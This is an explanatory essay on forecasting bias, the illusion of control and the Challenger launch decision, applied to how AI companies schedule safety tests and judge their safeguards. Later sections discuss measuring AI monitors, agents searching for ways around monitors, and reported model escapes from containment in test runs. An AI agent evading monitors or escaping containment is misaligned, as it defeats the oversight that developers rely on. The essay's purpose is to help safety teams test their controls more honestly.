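This explanation does not so far require wishful thinking, although Buehler and colleagues suspected that people are most likely to dismiss their past when they dislike what it implies. Another of their experiments, with 104 participants, ruled out boasting fairly well. The researchers told some of the students that they would compare predictions with results, which gave those students a reason not to boast. These students were just as optimistic as the others, so participants apparently believed their forecasts. On average, participants were 74 percent sure of finishing their school projects on time, and they finished 37 percent of them on time.

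MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, used cash prizes to test how motives affect predictions of completion time. Participants solved two timed sets of anagrams and predicted how long a third would take. MacDonald offered some of them money for finishing quickly and some money for an accurate prediction.

In her second experiment, people offered a prize for speed predicted shorter times, but they also finished faster. Someone who is about to try harder can reasonably predict a shorter time, so the predictions alone don't show wishful thinking. The reasons behind them are better evidence, because people offered a prize for speed were more likely to discount their earlier times and expect to improve, while people offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to average their earlier times. This is close to Kunda's account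 of motivated reasoning, in which a goal influences what evidence people use.

Paying participants for accuracy did not reliably reduce optimistic bias. In MacDonald's first experiment it increased the bias, mainly because those participants took longer on the anagrams, but the increase did not recur in the second experiment.

Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald returned to the question in a 1997 paper and found clearer signs of a motive. Taxpayers who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file early, were more overoptimistic about when they would file than those who did not expect one. Refunds were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a laboratory experiment in the same paper, the researchers controlled who had an incentive to be quick and again found that the incentive increased the bias.

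Wanting to finish early seems to make forecasts worse, at least sometimes, but people are overoptimistic even without a special incentive. One reason may be that they remember past tasks as taking less time than they did. Someone who honestly bases a forecast on such a memory will underestimate how long the next task will take.

### Estimates by professionals

Professionals make the same mistake as students, who have little practice at forecasting and usually lose little by being late. MacDonald describes a 1970 study by Kidd of engineers who planned overhauls of equipment, which Buehler and colleagues say was in power stations. The engineers gave ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the true time, but even the upper limits were too low. Their error was partly overprecision, since ranges that justified 95 percent confidence would have been much wider.

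The best-known research on software estimates comes from the Norwegian computer scientist Magne Jørgensen and his colleagues. In 2003, Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken reviewed surveys and found that 60 to 80 percent of projects ran over their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of about 30 to 40 percent. These overruns are much smaller than the 89 percent average cost overrun in a widely quoted report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Software developers are usually too optimistic, but stories about disastrous projects exaggerate how optimistic they are.

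Anchors make these estimates worse. In experiments by Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, software professionals who knew how much work a customer expected gave estimates closer to the customer's figure, even when the researchers told them that it was no guide to the actual effort. The estimators thought the figure had influenced them little or not at all. A published release date could have the same effect. An engineer asked "Can you finish the safety tests by the 15th?" will probably give an earlier date than one asked "How long will the safety tests take?"

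Group discussion may make people even more optimistic about completion times, as it did in three studies by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Participants' notes showed that they thought more about strengths, such as their teammates' skill, when they made forecasts in groups. They may also have wanted to seem positive. The researchers suggested collecting forecasts from individuals and combining them without discussion.

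Some common planning exercises also seem to have little effect on time estimates. MacDonald reports an experiment by Byram in which people estimated how long it would take to assemble a computer stand. Neither listing possible surprises nor estimating each component separately significantly changed the estimates. In the lawsuit experiment described earlier, however, litigants became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. This may be because litigants could find the weaknesses in a file that both sides had read, while someone who has never assembled the stand can only guess what will go wrong.

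*Planning for the planning fallacy*, an analysis on the Project Management Institute's website, compared forecasts with results in two datasets and found little or no planning fallacy in one of them, in either cost or duration. It also found that performance depended on how clients chose their contractors, and it rejected the idea that overruns come only from errors in thinking.

### Forecasts meant to win approval

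Unlike the students, who gained nothing by predicting an early date, the sponsor of a railway may get it built by forecasting a low cost. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, argues that many such forecasts are strategic misrepresentation. His 2002 study with two colleagues found that almost nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast. He argued that if the errors were honest, forecasts would have been too high about as often as too low. They would also have improved as planners gained experience, but the underestimates were no smaller than they had been decades earlier.

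The argument makes deliberate misstatement plausible but doesn't prove it. Honest people can all err in the same direction, as the thesis students did, and they can fail to learn from delays if they blame each one on a one-off event. Even without bias, selecting the lowest estimate could cause overruns. Suppose three honest contractors estimate a $10 million job at $8 million, $10 million and $12 million. The average is right, but the client hires the cheapest contractor and ends up 25 percent over budget.

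Private memos or emails with higher estimates would be better evidence of misrepresentation, as would a finding that rewarding accuracy removed most of the error.

Flyvbjerg recommends basing forecasts on the record of similar projects, a method known as reference class forecasting. The planner finds a set of comparable finished projects, works out how far each one overran its forecast, and uses the distribution of overruns to adjust the new forecast. For example, a company might look up its last 20 safety evaluations and find that half overran by at least 20 percent and a fifth by at least 60 percent. If the team estimates ten weeks for the next one, the company should allow 12 weeks for an even chance of finishing on time, and 16 weeks for about an 80 percent chance.

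The method is meant to correct for both wishful thinking and dishonesty. Past overruns include the effects of both, so a planner doesn't have to establish which one caused them. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler writes that the method has improved forecasts for large construction projects. He thinks it may also help with personal projects, though it takes so much work that it may not always be worthwhile.

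Forecasting from past projects works less well if the people making the forecast choose which projects to compare. Someone who wants a short schedule can leave out the two worst overruns on the grounds that those models were unusual. If they expect the company to add 20 percent to their estimate, they can also lower it in advance. An independent office could choose the past projects and keep the records, but it would have few good comparisons because AI companies have released few of their most capable models, and each may differ a great deal from the last.

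### METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether developers know how much time AI saves them. In its first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers forecast that AI would make them 24 percent faster. After the trial, they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

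METR (2026) reported in a February follow-up that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The trial was too small to show whether the slowdown was slight or severe, but even a 2 percent slowdown is more than 20 percentage points away from what the developers believed.

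Unlike the thesis students, these developers were wrong about work they had already finished. They did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way, so experience gave them little feedback on how AI affected their speed. Companies have a similar difficulty with safety measures, since a team that shortens its testing never sees what longer testing would have found.

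The trial can't show whether the developers were reasoning toward a conclusion they wanted, because METR paid them $150 an hour and didn't give one group more reason than another to hope that AI would work. They may have liked the tools, and they may also have mistaken less effort for less time, since waiting for a model to write code is easier than writing it.

One participant later wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the sample had a problem because he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks on which AI might have saved more time. He also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

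### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning members of the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
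| Late 2025, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no effect, but METR was mainly concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

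Omissions like this can hide a large effect. Suppose nine of a developer's tasks take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces her total from 38 hours to 20. If she submits only the first nine tasks, the trial will show no effect from AI.

Other problems made the measurements less reliable. Some developers did unrelated work while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

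METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent, but this relied on deliberately generous assumptions about the missing developers and tasks and was not presented as a best guess. The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to certain developers using early-2025 tools and is not a sound estimate of AI's current effect. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured may remain even if the slowdown does not, but the second trial was not reliable enough to tell.

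### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 researchers, engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easy. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though her project hardly needed one.

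METR doubts that the reported gains are accurate. Its staff examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could see public results for only two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what METR measured, and adjusted their answers, but they may also have overcorrected or done work that AI helps with less. If knowing about the gap did make them more accurate, this would be more encouraging than the lawsuit experiments, in which warning people about bias had no effect. People may find a measured error in their own kind of work harder to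 dismiss than a general warning.

Self-reports of this kind also matter for safety, because companies use them to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 for its report on Mythos. Inflated answers would make a company think automated research is closer than it is, which would give it a reason to be more cautious, so optimism about a tool doesn't always lead people to underestimate its dangers. But inflated answers could also persuade managers that a team can finish its safety tests in half the usual time.

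### The time left for safety tests

Schedule errors can reduce safety work even when nobody underestimates how long the tests will take. Suppose a company plans six weeks of final training and then three weeks of safety tests, and announces a release at the end of week nine. If training takes 30 percent longer than planned, an ordinary overrun for software, it ends almost two weeks late, and the company must either postpone the release or complete the tests in just over a week.

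Buehler and colleagues found that deadlines strongly influenced when students finished. Of the participants with a deadline for a school project, 81 percent met it, but only 39 percent finished by the earlier date they had predicted. A fixed release date could likewise get a safety report finished on time, but the team might meet the date by running fewer tests. A company can reduce this risk by fixing the length of the testing period and delaying the release when training runs late.

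More time doesn't ensure that a team will judge a worrying result soundly. A team with six weeks to examine a model's attempt to delete files may spend them looking for a harmless explanation, and a team with two days may recognize the danger at once. Developers eventually find out that a schedule was wrong, but a team that mistakes a dangerous model for a faulty test may not discover its mistake before the release. None of the forecasting studies asked people to interpret an ambiguous warning, so they are only indirect evidence of how AI staff would interpret one.

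## Whether people overestimate their control over outcomes

A developer may recognize that a model is dangerous and still be too confident that she can contain it. In *The Illusion of Control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) introduced the term "illusion of control" for expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. Langer studied games of chance, where players cannot influence the result.

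### Langer's lottery tickets

*The Deployment of Personal Luck* (Wohl and Enzle, 2002) describes Ellen Langer's best-known experiment, in which an experimenter offered to sell lottery tickets to people at work. Some buyers chose their ticket from an array, and the experimenter gave the others theirs. Before the draw, the experimenter asked the buyers how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024). The choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

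Langer proposed that some features of skilled activities, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement, make people feel confident even when the outcome depends on chance. A tennis player does better if she chooses her own racket and knows it well, but a gambler gains nothing by choosing a ticket. In another of Langer's experiments, reviewed by Clark and Wohl (2021), some participants got their lottery ticket bit by bit over several days and others got it all at once. On the day of the draw, both groups could exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Sixty-four percent of those who got their ticket over several days kept it, compared with 32 percent of the others.

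All these cues are present when a team builds a monitoring system for an AI agent. The team chooses the design, works on it for months, knows it well and may be competing with other companies. But choosing the design and knowing it well can also make the system better, so the team's confidence may be justified.

### Liking a ticket and expecting it to win

People may ask a high price for a lottery ticket without thinking it is likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021) that Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so the people who chose their tickets may have liked them more. The choosers may also have expected more regret if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won.

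Bar-Hillel and Neter found evidence that people are reluctant to trade lottery tickets because they might regret it. They gave students tickets and offered each a different ticket plus a little money in exchange. Fewer than half accepted, although more than 90 percent accepted the same offer when the item was a pen. Their controls ruled out the possibility that students overrated their own ticket's chances.

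Other researchers had trouble reproducing Langer's result. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried four times without success. *Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) also found no evidence of the illusion in an economic experiment.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. To distinguish feeling in control from simply liking an option, they measured how likely participants thought they were to win and how much they would bet, since liking a number gives someone little reason to bet more on it. In one experiment, participants either picked a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet an average of 21 cents.

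The researchers also checked that people would bet more if they felt in control. When each of the six numbers had a 35 percent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 percent, choosers could improve their odds by picking a good number, and they bet 25 cents while non-choosers bet 20.

People who made their own choice did seem slightly overconfident when the researchers asked for probabilities. In one experiment, a computer showed three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar. People who chose a box gave it, on average, a 35.6 percent chance of containing the dollar, and people who received one at random gave theirs 32.1 percent.

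A difference like this can appear even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the chances. Suppose 20 people in 100 wrongly believe that the middle box has a 50 percent chance and the other two have 25 percent each, while everyone else knows that the chances are equal. If people can choose, those 20 take the middle box, and the average estimate all 100 people give for their own box is 36.7 percent. If a computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the 20 get the middle box, and the average is 33.3 percent.

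Klusowski and colleagues tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. If choosing creates an illusion of control, people should give their favorite box a higher chance after they choose than before. Monson and colleagues later repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and counted how many gave the boxes unequal chances.

| When people gave their estimates | Average chance given to favorite box, Klusowski's 16th experiment | Same measure, 17th experiment | People who gave unequal chances, Monson |
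|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had a box | 39.9% | 38.0% | 20.7% |
| After choosing a box | 38.4% | 37.3% | 22.0% |
| After receiving one at random | 39.7% | 40.6% | 22.2% |

Choosing a box did not raise the estimates. About a fifth of the people in the larger study held mistaken beliefs about the boxes, but such beliefs were about as common among those who had not chosen a box as among those who had. Superstitious people and those with more severe gambling problems were more likely to hold these beliefs.

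These experiments are strong evidence that choice alone rarely creates an illusion of control, but they did not test competition, familiarity or long involvement. Some of Langer's other work has held up better. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated a coin-tossing experiment by Langer and Jane Roth, in which people who saw more wins early on rated their ability to predict the tosses more highly. They found the effect again, although it was smaller than they expected. According to FORRT's entry on *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a second replication had mixed results but also found higher ratings after early wins.

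An AI company could get inflated forecasts even if choosing a safeguard has no effect on an engineer's confidence in it. Engineers who can choose tend to pick the safeguard they already think is best, and sometimes they think so because they have overestimated it. If the company asks each engineer only about the safeguard she picked, it will collect many of these overestimates. Forecasts from lawyers who choose their own cases may be inflated for the same reason.

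### When people have some control

Unlike lottery players, developers and drivers have some control over outcomes. Alpha Architect's *The Illusion of Control* (2014) describes a 1993 study by Frank McKenna, in which 99 university staff and students compared their risk of an accident with other drivers' on a scale from −5 (much less likely) to +5 (much more likely). The average answer was −1.41 when they imagined driving and 0.01 when they imagined being a passenger. General optimism should have lowered both figures, so control seems to matter. But participants may have overestimated their skill relative to other drivers (overplacement), rather than how much a skilled driver can do to prevent an accident.

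*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) examines what happens when experimenters vary how much control people have. Collins's post *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes a task in which participants clicked a mouse to change the color of a screen. People overestimated their control when the click worked 0 or 15 percent of the time, underestimated it when the click worked 85 percent of the time, and judged it accurately when the click always worked.

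Gino and colleagues proposed that people simply make imperfect estimates of how much control they have. Suppose someone starts out expecting her clicks to work half the time. After a few clicks, she isn't sure what she has seen, so she weighs her expectation and the evidence equally. In the table, the evidence is assumed to be accurate on average.

| Actual control | Her estimate | Participants' estimates in the mouse experiment |
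|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | Too high |
| 15% | 32.5% | Too high |
| 85% | 67.5% | Too low |
| 100% | 75% | Accurate |

She has no wish to feel powerful, but she overestimates her control when she has little and underestimates it when she has a lot. Moore and Healy used the same idea of imperfect information in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* to explain why people overrate their scores on hard quizzes. This idea explains the last row less well, though when a click works every time, the pattern may be easy enough to recognize that people trust what they see.

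Another problem with experiments in which people have no control is that they can only err by overestimating it. If nine people correctly answer that they have no control and a tenth mistakenly answers 20 percent, the average is 2 percent, and nobody can answer −20 percent to balance it. Ordinary mistakes will therefore look like an illusion of control in any lottery experiment that asks people to rate their influence.

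The data behind the 2011 paper are in some doubt. Don Moore states on Many Co-Authors' page about the source of the data, *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, that Francesca Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the paper's second study largely reproduced its results.

If this account is right, AI staff could overestimate a weak safeguard without any motive to do so, simply because they know little about it and have mostly worked with safeguards that performed better. More testing would correct this error, but it might not correct one caused by wishful thinking.

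### Traders in the City of London

The main field study comes from finance. *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003) tested 107 people at four organizations. Alpha Architect identifies these as investment banks in London and counts 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers among the participants.

*Illusion of Control* (De Palma, 2007) reprints Bloomberg columnist Mark Gilbert's description of one of the tests. A line on a computer screen started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The traders read that pressing the keys Z, X or C might affect the line, and afterward they rated how much influence they had. The keys did nothing. Some traders realized this, while others were convinced they had been in full control.

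Traders who thought they had more control earned less in total pay and received lower ratings from their managers. According to the column, the illusion of control was associated with lower desk profits but not with poorer risk management, analytical ability or people skills. Risk management is probably the part of a trader's job most like containing an AI system, so the lack of an association there weakens the comparison with developers.

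The illusion may have caused the poor performance. A trader who thinks he can influence a price may hold on to a losing position when he should sell. But losing money could also cause the illusion by making traders more eager to feel in control. Or some traders may be quicker to notice when two things are unrelated, which would help them see that the keys did nothing and ignore false patterns in the market.

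The keys never worked, so the experiment could not distinguish traders who always overestimate their control from traders who misjudge it in both directions, as the calibration account suggests they might. The researchers could have told them apart by adding a version in which the keys worked most of the time. To learn whether the illusion lowers profits, they could have trained a randomly chosen group of traders to recognize when they had no control, then compared that group's later profits with the other traders'.

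### How an AI company could test for the bias

This research applies to AI companies by analogy, because the participants bought lottery tickets, opened boxes and pressed keys. A company could test its own staff more directly by comparing their forecasts of how often a safeguard will work with how often it does. For example, engineers might forecast how many of 1,000 attempts to copy confidential files a monitor will stop, and another team would then make the attempts and count how many it stopped.

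To tell whether its engineers exaggerate their control, a company would have to compare their forecasts for strong safeguards as well as weak ones. Suppose a filter stops only 20 percent of attempts. An engineer who knows little about it, and gives equal weight to a prior guess of 50 percent and evidence pointing to 20 percent, will forecast 35 percent. An engineer who exaggerates her control might forecast 40 percent. Both forecasts are too high, so the company can't tell which engineer is exaggerating. For a monitor that stops 90 percent, the first engineer will underestimate its success at 70 percent, while the second might still overestimate it at 95 percent.

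The company should also get forecasts from people who had no part in building the safeguards, for comparison. Even better, it could ask engineers for forecasts on every proposed safeguard before assigning them to safeguards at random, then ask again later. This would prevent the selection effect that Klusowski and colleagues found with the boxes. But the engineers will learn about their safeguard as they build it, so the company still has to compare their second forecasts with the measured results.

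People can't measure their control by counting good outcomes alone, because some would have happened anyway. Nick Paumgarten wrote in The New Yorker, as quoted by Alpha Architect, that the door-close button doesn't work in most modern elevators. People press it and the door eventually closes, so they keep believing the button works. Likewise, if an agent behaves well in 990 of 1,000 runs with a monitor on, its developers may credit the monitor. But if the agent behaves well in 980 of 1,000 runs with the monitor off, the monitor has improved the outcome in only about 10 runs. The company can measure this difference by switching the monitor off at random in a closed test environment where the agent can't do damage.

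A measured success rate also applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made. Unlike a lottery, a capable agent may try one method after another until it finds a way around the monitor. Staff who forecast that the monitor will catch 99 percent of attempts, and confirm it with 1,000 scripted ones, could still be badly wrong about an agent that searches for methods the monitor misses.

The containment failures at OpenAI in 2026 can't replace such a test, because a failure doesn't by itself show what staff had expected. Five escapes in 5,000 runs would match the forecast of a team that expected one escape per 1,000 runs, but would show serious overconfidence in a team that expected one per million.

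## Warning signs before the Challenger, Columbia and Titan losses

After some disasters, investigators collect enough memos, meeting records and testimony to establish what staff expected beforehand. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

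### Five years of damaged seals

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem with the booster joint to a pressure test in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight. The designers had expected pressure to close the joint more tightly, but it opened instead. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, considered the design unacceptable without changes. In 1978 he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior. A year later they sent another, and the Commission found no reply.

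Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they calculated how much damage a ring could survive and kept flying the shuttle.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once pressure built up | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
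| February 1984 | Gas had damaged primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, soot had passed primary rings and heat had reached a backup ring | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had started to erode | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

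The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, and his colleagues attributed it to a ring that had never sealed. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joint to check the rings. Mulloy's group concluded that the pressure had been too low, so putty in the joint had hidden the fault, and they raised the pressure for later flights. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the erosion model had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the joints between the booster's segments, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger.

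The stronger leak check also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage or leaks rose from 12 to 56 percent after one pressure increase and to 88 percent after another. Both organizations knew about this side effect, but they wanted to be sure the joints passed the check.

Reports of the O-ring problem became less alarming as they moved up through NASA. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that cold made leaks more likely. The version for the top-level review was a single chart that did not mention temperature. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that he had proposed this because he "was asked to do it."

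### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted overnight temperatures near 20°F, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah arranged a telephone conference with Marshall and the launch site. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the joint could kill a crew, argued that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal it in time. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

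The managers at Marshall objected. According to testimony collected by the Rogers Commission, George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

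Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. Shifting the burden of proof in this way can reverse a decision even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes. A manager who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster will stop the launch if she needs proof that it is safe, but allow it if she needs proof that it is unsafe.

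Marshall's managers spent about two hours questioning the advice to delay the launch. When Thiokol reversed itself, they asked for the new recommendation in writing and asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The managers already expected the joint to work, so prior beliefs could explain the difference in scrutiny, as they could in the saliva experiment.

Both sides also overlooked the best evidence, which was the comparison between flights with and without O-ring damage. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly had no figures to show that cold mattered more. The participants compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. Heat or gas had affected rings in the joints between segments on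 all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is less than half a percent. The rings were at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

This mistake is poor evidence of wishful thinking, because the engineers who opposed the launch made it too, even though the missing flights would have strengthened their case against it.

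Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled at their level and did not pass the warning to the officials with final authority: the shuttle program's manager, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters and the launch director. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about Thiokol's limit. These officials approved the launch because they lacked information, though bias may have affected the people below them.

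### How likely NASA thought a loss was

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

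For failures of the shuttle's main engines alone, he collected estimates from more groups.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

These estimates differed among engineers as well as between engineers and managers. Rocketdyne's engineers considered a failure about 33 times less likely than Marshall's engineers did. The gap is consistent with people overrating a product they built and sell, but Rocketdyne's engineers also knew the engine better than anyone. Feynman interviewed some of these people informally, so the figures do not come from a careful survey.

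Flight experience could not justify the managers' estimate. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, NASA would have had a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before Challenger. A safety officer assessing the boosters had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection of parts might reduce this to slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that crewed flights were different and that their probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman noted that it was unclear whether this was a forecast or a goal. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two of them in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

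Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding NASA, which would be strategic misrepresentation if they knew the figure was wrong. Or they may have believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. His evidence can't show which is correct, and he did not test whether a wish for success had influenced the managers' sincere beliefs.

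Richard Feynman came closest to describing motivated reasoning when he examined the rules for certifying the shuttle's engines. NASA had originally required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as it would allow in service. Inspectors then found cracks in turbine blades, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the new limit. Defenders of the limit called it conservative because one engine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other engines that had run that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Staff also proposed to count only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

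Tests showed that an O-ring in the shuttle's boosters would fail if erosion reached a depth of one radius, and the worst erosion on the January 1985 flight had reached a third of that depth. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designer had not meant the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor left.

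Feynman thought NASA relaxed its criteria because engineers could not meet the original ones in time for scheduled launches. He wrote that the changes were subtle and that people often supported them with "apparently logical arguments". This fits Kunda's theory that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it.

However, Feynman found no such decline in the team that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and staff treated any error it found as serious, even though it was caught before flight. The team worked for the same agency and had to support the same launch schedule, so pressure to launch did not erode standards everywhere. Having an independent group whose job was to find faults may have kept the software team's standards high.

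### Vaughan's explanation

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. These are different accusations, because managers who should have known but did not may have sincerely believed the joints were safe.

Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she decided misconduct required breaking rules, so she examined the violations the Commission had identified. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, she found that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's rules. For example, NASA had a formal procedure for waiving safety requirements. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejected the popular picture of "amorally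 calculating managers" and attributed the accident to "mistake, not misconduct".

Her alternative was the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, analyzed it and concluded that the shuttle could fly safely with that much damage. When the shuttle returned, they came to see the damage as normal, and slightly worse damage on a later flight seemed like a small step. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture as causes.

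Much of the Commission's evidence supports her, since it shows that people who later took opposite sides had accepted the O-ring damage together for years. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience because tests had shown that the backup ring would work during the first moments after ignition. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who argued against the launch at Kennedy Space Center, had signed the letter a few weeks earlier asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint that he later waived, which suggests that he was not trying to conceal the danger.

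Gradual acceptance of damage doesn't explain all of the evidence. NASA's own rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's manager about a launch constraint, and the Commission found that he did not know about this one. It also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice in order to accommodate a major customer. If so, the reversal was at least partly a commercial decision.

Vaughan's account is compatible with motivated reasoning, because people who reason this way are sincere and can follow every rule. The two explanations differ on why people accepted the damage. If habit and past success were enough, a group with no interest in the launch schedule should also have accepted it after seeing the same flights. Nobody assembled such a group, and the closest comparison is Ray's 1979 visit to an O-ring manufacturer. Its staff looked at the data and first thought that NASA was asking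 the ring to do more than its designers had intended. They had no launch schedule to protect, but they also hadn't seen any successful flights.

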